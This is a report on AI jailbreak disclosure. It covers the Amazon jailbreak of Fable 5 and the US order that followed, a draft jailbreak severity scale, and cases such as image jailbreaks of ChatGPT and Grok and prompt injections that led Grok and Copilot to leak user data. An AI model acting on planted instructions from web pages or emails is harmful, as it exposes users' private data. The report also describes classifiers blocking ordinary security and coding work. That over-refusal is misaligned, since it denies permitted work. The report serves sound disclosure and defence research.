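Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials about the reported jailbreak on Thursday 11 June. Accounts differ on how this happened. Herrera and Nolan (2026) wrote in *The week that changed AI* that Jassy mentioned it on a call about something else, and that officials urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, Cai and Haslett (2026) cited a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the government had asked for feedback. At least five other companies called officials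 that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

By Friday morning the matter had reached the White House chief of staff. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had seen Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with senior officials that day. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it didn't explain. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and users lost access by about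 10 p.m.

The order required a licence before Anthropic could give either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the government had this power. Someone who types a question and gets an answer never receives the model itself, and one regulation the Commerce Department cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

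### Who heard first

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", but they give no date. On 15 June, Kahn (2026) wrote that it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic, or why it had tested the safeguards. Anthropic's posts about the episode don't give the date either. Anthropic probably heard before the government did, but the public accounts don't prove it.

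The accounts show that Anthropic had hardly any time to fix the flaw. Fable 5 had been public for two days when Jassy spoke to officials, and none of them mentions an agreed disclosure window. CERT/CC, by comparison, normally allows 45 days.

Amazon may not have broken the rules of coordinated disclosure, which mainly limit publication, because it told a government rather than the public. A finder who thinks a technique could help people attack banks has good reason to warn the authorities early. But nobody can retrain and test a classifier in 90 minutes, so if that was the deadline, Anthropic could meet it only by withdrawing the models.

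The administration blames Anthropic for what followed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote in a post the next day that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that "Dario refused" (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cited a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said Anthropic's initial position was that "this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve it. Both accounts could be roughly true if Anthropic offered to work on the problem but wouldn't take the model down in the meantime.

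The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials were already unhappy that Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 the government had approved. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, though it wasn't clear on what evidence. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House never raised Chinese access with the company.

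The government gave its fullest on-the-record account in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, testified before a congressional committee. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He wouldn't confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

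### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The company reports that when it tried the same tasks on less capable models, many of them could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight models Anthropic tried could do that too, even the small and cheap Haiku 4.5.

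That post appeared on 30 June. Anthropic's first statement, on the night of the order, had mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and had left out the exploit code. The omission may be innocent, since the company wrote the statement within hours, but it made the finding sound less serious.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. According to her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. They then took several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts that test whether a patch works. Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws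 this way every day. A script that tests a patch often has to trigger the original flaw, so the test scripts she describes and Anthropic's exploit demonstration may be the same thing.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris, who also signed, says her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore better evidence about what other models can do than about what Amazon found.

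Sacks had rejected Anthropic's argument two days before the letter came out, writing that it was hard to see how "a jailbreak allowing operability of a cyber weapon" could be anything but serious. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds that Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos.

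Sacks assumes that the jailbreak unlocked the abilities people feared, which Amazon's report doesn't seem to show. But Anthropic's comparison is also incomplete, because the flaws in Amazon's test were known or planted, and weaker models could find them. Such an easy test can't show whether the technique would let someone use Fable 5 to find a vulnerability that no other model could. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its post describes no trial on harder code. It was reasonable for the government to ask whether the jailbreak unlocked such abilities, and a few days of testing could have answered the question.

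Kessler told the committee that assessing models was the job of CAISI, the government's testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's specialists thought well of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate.

Other skilled testers had made more progress against Fable 5 than Anthropic's statement about universal jailbreaks suggests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own model card, according to which the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

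In the same week, a researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator separately claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and obtained material on hacking and chemistry. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the posted outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that others contained general, publicly available information, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. The claim may still have influenced the administration. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that a second researcher's jailbreak claim, along with Amazon's, had alarmed the administration, but it didn't name the researcher.

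### What the fix cost

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, but the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

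Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 already refused so much ordinary security work at launch that people joked about it that day. Anthropic had deliberately set the original classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin".

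Anthropic's post doesn't give the rate of false alarms, which is the number a programmer would most want. Suppose that 100 of a million coding requests use Amazon's technique and the rest are harmless. A classifier that catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests would stop 99 attacks, but it would also interrupt harmless work about 10,000 times.

The classifier also helps less than one might expect from the 99% figure. When it blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so someone who repeated Amazon's experiment might get much the same answers. The classifier helps mainly if the technique could have gotten more out of Fable 5 than Amazon's researchers did, and Anthropic maintains that it didn't.

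Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. She returned to the point in July in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, arguing that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5 and so must use a weaker model when Fable 5 refuses their security work, while attackers can use foreign models beyond the reach of US orders. She also expects other American developers to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid similar treatment.

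It isn't clear whether the classifier changed the government's mind. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that officials hadn't said which changes or assurances persuaded them. Anthropic had also promised government testers earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. In mid-June, a source familiar with the administration's thinking had told Axios that a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

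### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had argued for two weeks without an agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A scorer marks the jailbreak on four axes, which are combined into one rating, much as CVSS does for software flaws.

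| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
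| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | A trusted finder is keeping it confidential | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills, hacking for the first and using language models for the second, so a jailbreak that any beginner could carry out might still be useless to a professional attacker.

The scorer adds up the four marks and converts the total into one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

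Reviewers can raise the level this sum gives if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak exposed a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, because no quick fix exists, or because an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another unfixed one.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, so the scorer would have gone on to mark the other three axes and reached a higher level. Reviewers could then have raised the level further because Log4Shell was a critical new vulnerability, which the draft gives as a reason for doing so.

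Now suppose somebody jailbreaks a model today and the model finds the same vulnerability, Log4Shell. Every scanner already detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but attackers can now get the result in other ways.

If Anthropic is right that less capable models could match everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 off the market would also have no capability gain and would score CJS-0. If the technique could have reached Mythos-level abilities, it might have scored high. Both sides could have seen from the scale that they needed to test whether the technique reached those abilities, though the scale alone wouldn't have settled the argument in June.

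Measuring against existing tools makes sense when judging a single jailbreak, since blocking one route achieves little when attackers have several others. It works less well for the industry as a whole. If two companies released equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards, each could cite the other's model and score its own jailbreaks at zero. The same jailbreak would also be rated less severe every time a rival released a stronger model, even if attackers were doing more damage.

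A company can still be lenient despite the rule against lowering a score, because someone has to choose the four marks, and a zero on the first axis ends the process. AI Frontiers supports the scale but objects that developers generally grade reports about their own models and have an incentive to play the reports down. It calls for developers to publish their grading criteria and let finders appeal to an independent expert.

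A few days before Anthropic's draft came out, CNAS proposed that the government do this job. The National Security Agency and CAISI would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and rate them. CNAS suggests rating them on four axes, which overlap heavily with Anthropic's. One that Anthropic lacks is depth, which separates a jailbreak that works for a single answer from one that keeps working through a long conversation or agent task. Depth seems worth adding, because a hacking campaign takes many steps.

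The CJS scale covers only hacking, not biological weapons, self-harm or sexual images, and Anthropic excludes jailbreaks that only reveal a model's hidden instructions. Extending the scale would be difficult because its baseline is what other tools can already do, which is reasonable for finding software bugs but strange for encouraging a teenager to self-harm.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that any problem nobody can fully solve needs a standard measure of severity, so that organisations know what to deal with first. In August, AI Frontiers said a shared framework was still only beginning to emerge, and called on other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. Even a widely adopted scale wouldn't bind the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the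 government's officially voluntary process for sharing models before release.

### A new way to report jailbreaks

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5, and said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. According to AI Frontiers, people who report a jailbreak can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other companies whose models have the same flaw.

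These terms are almost the reverse of those in Anthropic's private bounty for biological jailbreaks, which pays finders but restricts what they can say. AI Frontiers attributes the difference to outside pressure rather than the size of the risk, since Anthropic badly needed to show after June that it took hacking jailbreaks seriously. A more charitable explanation is that security researchers expect to publish what they find and might not have used a programme that stopped them. Someone who finds a biological jailbreak and won't sign the agreement still has no comparable programme.

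## Do reports get fixed, and does publishing them make products safer?

Companies fix many of the flaws that outsiders report, but a fix can take from a day to most of a year, and testers often find very similar flaws soon afterwards. Publishing a flaw seems to make companies fix it faster, but whether it makes anyone safer depends largely on whether they can fix it completely.

### From report to outcome in 2026

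In May 2026 the security start-up Mindgard changed a word or two in a prompt that people were sharing online to make funny pictures. ChatGPT responded with sexualised images and scenes of graphic violence, although the prompt asked for neither. According to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, which carries a BBC report of 18 June, Mindgard sent OpenAI its findings that month and got only an automated reply. The researchers think OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got round the block. OpenAI did more after the BBC contacted it, and announced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard made a few more small changes to the prompt and still got disturbing images.

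Mindgard told OpenAI on 28 January that users could make ChatGPT produce sexualised images of real people, and it published the finding three weeks later, according to its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed a flaw of this kind, presumably the same one. In June Mindgard showed the BBC a new image it had made by another method.

The altered prompt from May also worked on Grok. Mindgard told Grok's maker, xAI, on 12 June and received an automated reply the same day. Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published on 14 July, lists no further reply. The company, by then also known as SpaceXAI, didn't respond to Axios either. Its terms of service warn that Grok may produce sexual or violent output depending on what users type, so xAI could argue that some of these images break no rule.

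The security firm Adversa AI found a flaw in Grok that exposed users' data. If a user asked Grok to summarise a web page that an attacker had prepared, Grok could, without warning, send the attacker the user's name, rough location, subscription level and everything the user had typed in that conversation. According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), the firm reported the flaw on 3 June, both directly to xAI and through its bounty programme. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no timetable for a fix, and it did not answer when Adversa wrote again on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, and on 20 August Adversa published an account without the working attack text. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported the same day that Grok was still leaking the data.

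Adversa used a related attack to get forbidden content out of Google's Gemini. It didn't tell Google, because Google's disclosure programme doesn't accept jailbreaks. By August the attack worked much less often, though Adversa couldn't tell whether new filters, a new model or both were responsible. xAI, by contrast, had known about a security flaw for 11 weeks, and that flaw did not improve over the summer.

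xAI has a history here. In 2024 a researcher spent weeks answering the company's questions about ways to steal data through Grok, only for xAI to close every report as "Informational". The researcher gave this as the reason for going public, in a passage quoted by Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*.

The company moved much faster in July 2026, when a researcher published evidence that its coding tool, Grok Build, was uploading far more of customers' code than it needed. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that the uploads appeared to stop soon afterwards, without users installing anything, and that within days the company promised to delete all the data it had received. Switching off an upload is probably far easier than stopping prompt injection, so the faster response doesn't show that xAI only listens to bad publicity.

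Microsoft does fix reported flaws, though it can take months. *CoSnitch* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes a flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. One click on a crafted link let an attacker take data from the email, files and calendar that the victim had connected to Copilot. A related weakness let a web page plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory. Varonis reported both problems in December 2025, and Microsoft patched them on 18 August 2026. The flaw received a CVE identifier and a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers and hasn't explained what it changed.

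Microsoft says that business customers were unaffected and that users need do nothing, according to ThreatCluster's *CoSnitch Attack Exposes Microsoft Copilot Vulnerabilities*. That is fine if nobody exploited the flaw, and Varonis has seen no sign that anyone did. But the United Nations University advises that the only reliable way to clear planted instructions is to review and reset Copilot's memory by hand, so the patch may not have removed anything an attacker planted before August.

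Varonis found a similar flaw in Rovo, the assistant built into Atlassian's workplace tools Jira and Confluence. Again, one click could send company data to the public web. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports that Varonis published its analysis on 7 August and that Atlassian has fixed the flaw, but gives no date for the fix and quotes nobody from Atlassian. Varonis' *RovoBlast* reports that Atlassian fixed the flaw before Varonis' presentation at DEF CON that month.

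The most recent case is from 3 December, when Cato AI Labs, the research team of a network security company, published three flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker only had to send an email, which the victim didn't need to open. Copilot would read it while answering an ordinary work question and could then pass confidential data to the attacker. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest timeline. According to Microsoft's advisory, customers don't need to do anything, and Cato knows of no real attacks.

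All dates in the table are from 2026 unless it gives another year. A dash means that the published accounts give no answer.

| Flaw and finder | Reported | Acknowledged | Fixed | Published | Found again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: sexualised images of real people (Mindgard) | 28 January | – | By June, according to OpenAI | 19 February | By June, using another method |
| ChatGPT: violent and sexualised images (Mindgard) | May | Automated reply | Extra safeguards in June | 18 June | June and July, after small changes |
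| Grok: similar images (Mindgard) | 12 June | Automated reply, 12 June | – | 14 July | Still worked just before publication |
| Grok: leak of chats (Adversa) | 3 June | Yes, date not given | Not by 20 August | 20 August | Still worked on 19 August |
| Copilot Personal: leak of connected data (Varonis) | December 2025 | – | 18 August | 18 August | – |
| Rovo: leak of company data (Varonis) | – | – | By August | 7 August | – |
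| Microsoft 365 Copilot: three leaks (Cato) | 29 July to 20 August | – | 17 September, 11 and 15 November | 3 December | – |

### Do security fixes come faster and last longer?

These cases don't suggest that companies fix leaks faster than bad images, even though everyone agrees that a leak is a flaw and an engineer can usually find the cause. Microsoft took between 28 and 50 days to fix the first of the three flaws Cato reported and between 83 and 109 days to fix the other two, depending on when Cato reported each one. It took about eight months to fix the flaw Varonis reported. xAI still hadn't fixed the one Adversa reported after 78 days. OpenAI acted on the violent images within seven weeks, although it didn't do enough.

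Companies can be much quicker. OpenAI took one business day to fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that the US government's testers reported in 2025. Those testers already worked closely with OpenAI, which may explain the speed of the fix better than the kind of flaw they found.

Security fixes look more durable than fixes to image safeguards. Mindgard got round OpenAI's image safeguards twice, but none of the accounts describes anyone exploiting the Copilot or Rovo flaws again after they were patched.

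This difference depends heavily on what counts as the same flaw, however. Mindgard treats a reworded prompt as the old flaw coming back. Security companies give each new route out of Copilot its own name, and often its own CVE identifier, and there have been plenty of routes:

- In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, which could steal data without the user doing anything, as SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported.
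- In January 2026 Varonis disclosed a leak that kept running after the user had closed the chat, as described in Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026).
- In June Varonis disclosed another, which could expose emails, calendar details and files. Microsoft labelled it critical but scored it only 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).
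- Varonis's August flaw and Cato's three in December followed.

Cato bought Aim Security in September 2025, so the team behind EchoLeak also found the December flaws. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel one year later, and the team concludes that "too little progress has been made". Cato thinks the underlying weakness is that Copilot can't reliably tell untrusted content from genuine instructions. If that is the flaw, Microsoft has never fixed it. The number of fixes depends on what counts as a flaw, since OpenAI may have fixed dozens if each wording of a prompt is a separate one.

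The two kinds of repair still differ, because Copilot has a limited number of ways to send data out of a company, whereas a request for a violent picture can be worded in endless ways. The number of ways out can grow, though, since Microsoft keeps adding features. Two of Cato's three leaks went out through Copilot's ability to create files and to run code. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that Microsoft's documentation had described the code feature as cut off from the outside network.

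The seven cases in the table can't settle the matter, mainly because of how cases come to be published. Security companies usually wait for a patch before they publish a leak, so nearly every leak the public hears about has a fix. With content flaws, a failed fix is itself newsworthy. If half of all content fixes held but testers wrote only about the ones that didn't, every published example would show a failed fix.

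The kind of flaw is also hard to separate from the company, because most of the leaks here were Microsoft's and most of the images were OpenAI's. Only xAI had both kinds, and it made no visible fix for either.

A company could answer the question from its own records by sorting every report it received in a year by type, counting the days to the first fix, and repeating each attack a month later with a fixed number of tries. Google came closest when it reported that about one in six early AI reports led to a change, but that statement leaves out how long the changes took and whether they lasted.

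### Larger measurements

Ryan Schoen's *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) covers 376 flaws in ordinary software that Google's Project Zero reported to vendors between 2019 and 2021, under its 90-day deadline. Vendors had fixed 93% of them. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018. So Microsoft's two slower fixes for Cato, which took 83 days or more, were slow even by the standards of ordinary software.

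In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested a jailbreak that was already circulating widely on two OpenAI models in March 2023 and again in June, using 100 questions that a model ought to refuse. GPT-4 directly answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, while the older GPT-3.5 only fell from 100% to 96%.

Publicity alone didn't stop early jailbreaks from working. In *"Do Anything Now"*, Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them succeeded 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

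Those models were retired long ago. In OpenAI's more recent retests, GPT-6 Astra resisted old cybersecurity jailbreaks far better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, which suggests that developers now get much better at blocking known attacks from one model to the next. But resisting known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist slightly altered ones, such as Mindgard's, which changed only two words.

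### The argument over publication

The usual case for publishing is that companies ignore people who write to them privately. Mindgard received an automated reply, but the company later gave the BBC a statement and added safeguards. Adversa heard nothing from xAI for two months. In the Gemini case, though, the product improved without a report or press coverage. Companies change their models all the time, so some improvements that follow an article would have happened without it.

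Users can also learn from published reports how to protect themselves, which matters most when a company is slow to fix a flaw. Grok Build's customers learned that they might need to replace passwords and keys stored in their code, since deleting the uploaded copies couldn't undo the exposure. Organisations can't fully remove Rovo from Atlassian's tools, but Varonis told them to disconnect services they don't use, switch off browsing agents they don't need, and keep legal and personnel files where Rovo can't access them.

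Users can do less about content flaws. Parents might keep a child off ChatGPT after reading about the violent images. But a woman whose face somebody puts into a sexualised picture may never have used ChatGPT, and she can't protect herself by changing a setting.

Sharing the evidence also lets others check a firm's claims. Axios's journalists could try Mindgard's prompt on Grok only because Mindgard showed it to them. They failed to reproduce the result, which is useful information the public wouldn't otherwise have. This is a good reason to show the evidence to someone independent, but a weaker reason to publish it.

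The first objection to publishing is that attackers can use the reports. The BBC withheld Mindgard's prompt but reported that it was a slight alteration of a widely shared one, which leaves anyone who wants those images with far fewer prompts to try. Publishing may have given attackers a similar clue about Copilot. When Varonis's January leak became public, Microsoft had not yet fixed another flaw that the firm had reported in December, which also began with one click on a genuine-looking link. Microsoft took seven more months to patch it. Nobody seems to have exploited this second flaw, but anyone who had read about the first had a fair idea of where to look.

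Some flaws also have no complete fix. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told the BBC that protecting models is "a game of cat and mouse". A tester who publishes a leak can expect the company to close it and end the danger, but publishing a way to make violent images may only teach more people how to make them.

Critics can also argue that publicity favours the most shocking findings. Mindgard named its July post after snuff films and a pornographic magazine, compared the two products' sexual images at length, and included a sales pitch with the results. Testers have commercial reasons to do this, and journalists have their own. A chatbot that gives poor advice about tenancy law might harm far more people but would never get such a headline. However, shocking pictures aren't the only way to get attention. The firms that found the leaks got plenty of coverage for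 rather dry work, helped by names like CoSnitch and RovoBlast.

Mindgard researcher Jim Nightingale told the BBC that the images had left him "shaken, and in tears". A finding that is good for business can also be sincere and important, so it would be unfair to treat his report as mere marketing.

### What happened with ordinary software

Economists and security researchers have studied this argument for about 20 years, using records of vulnerabilities, patches and attacks.

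The best-known work on whether disclosure speeds up patches is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang. Using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities, they estimated that a vendor was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day once the flaw was public. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC had made the disclosure. OpenAI's quicker response to the BBC than to Mindgard fits that last result, if one thinks of the BBC as the better-known messenger.

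The researchers didn't randomly assign which flaws became public, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. For example, flaws that leak early may be ones that many people have noticed, and a vendor might have fixed those quickly anyway.

Vendors have a financial reason to fix vulnerabilities. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) found that a vendor's shares lost about 0.6% on average when a vulnerability became public, and more if the vendor had no patch ready.

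Attacks tend to increase after a flaw is disclosed. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers for flaws that were attacked before they became public, and found 18. Attackers had used these flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the volume of attacks then rose by as much as 100,000 times. Many of the later attacks must have hit computers that already had the patch. The 312-day average is at least as important as the increase, because it shows that keeping a flaw secret doesn't stop attackers who already know about it.

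*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, 2015) compared security flaws that finders had published in full with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Attacks on the fully published flaws started sooner and spread to more targets, although the total number of attacks was about the same.

Publishing a flaw can get it fixed sooner but can also increase attacks, so whether it reduces the total number of attacks depends on which effect is larger. Suppose a vendor that hears about a flaw privately takes 100 days on average to fix it, and attackers use it once a day until then, for a total of 100 attacks. If publication makes a fix two and a half times as likely on any given day, the average wait drops to 40 days. Publication then reduces the total as long as there are fewer than 2.5 attacks a day. If attacks increase tenfold, there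 will be 400 of them, compared with 100 if the flaw had stayed private.

The best outcome is a fast fix without attacks, which a publication deadline is meant to produce. The vendor hurries to patch the flaw before publication, and if it finishes in time, attackers learn nothing until the patch exists.

An older question is whether finding flaws makes software safer at all. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla argued that if a program contains an enormous number of flaws, removing a few barely hinders attackers, while each announcement endangers people who are slow to patch. He found no clear evidence in the available data that the supply of flaws was running down. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied 7.5 years of the operating system OpenBSD and found that people were discovering flaws in its oldest code less and less often. This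 suggests that the supply was shrinking, but slowly, since half of those old flaws survived for at least 2.6 years.

### Which findings carry over to chatbots

The finding that public pressure speeds up fixes probably applies to AI products too, since embarrassment motivates companies whether or not there is a patch to install, but the size of the effect may differ. Arora and colleagues studied vendors that mostly knew how to fix their software. Publicity can get Microsoft to block a route for data to leave Copilot sooner, but it can't give Microsoft a reliable way to separate instructions from content. The new classifier for Fable 5, for example, arrived within three weeks, but only after a government order, and it still didn't catch everything.

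In the software studies, some of the danger comes from attackers who study a patch and then attack users who haven't installed it. Hosted products largely avoid this problem. When Cato published, 18 days after Microsoft's last fix, no customers were still waiting to install it. Once a company has completely closed a leak in a hosted product, publishing the details is therefore safer than it would be for ordinary software. The main remaining risk is to other companies with the same weakness. Varonis found such a weakness in Rovo by trying a pattern it had already found in Copilot.

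Publishing a flaw looks much harder to justify when the flaw has no complete fix. In the example above, publication could do more good than harm because it cut the wait for a fix from 100 days to 40. If no fix is coming, publication can't shorten the wait, and any extra attacks it causes are a net harm unless the warning helps users or leads the company to withdraw the feature.

That makes the finding about limited disclosure especially relevant, and it probably applies even more strongly to jailbreaks because they are easy to copy. Adversa came fairly close to limited disclosure with Grok. It withheld its working attack but explained the method in considerable detail while Grok was still vulnerable.

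The hope that fixing reported flaws will eventually use up the supply carries over least well to generative AI. It is plausible for the routes by which data can leave a product like Copilot, at least if Microsoft closes them faster than it adds new ones. For violent images, it makes more sense to measure how hard they are to produce. Mindgard could have done this when it returned to ChatGPT in July, but it wrote only that the behaviour was "still present". If it had counted its attempts in May and again in July, readers could have seen whether OpenAI's safeguards had made the images harder to produce, and by how much.
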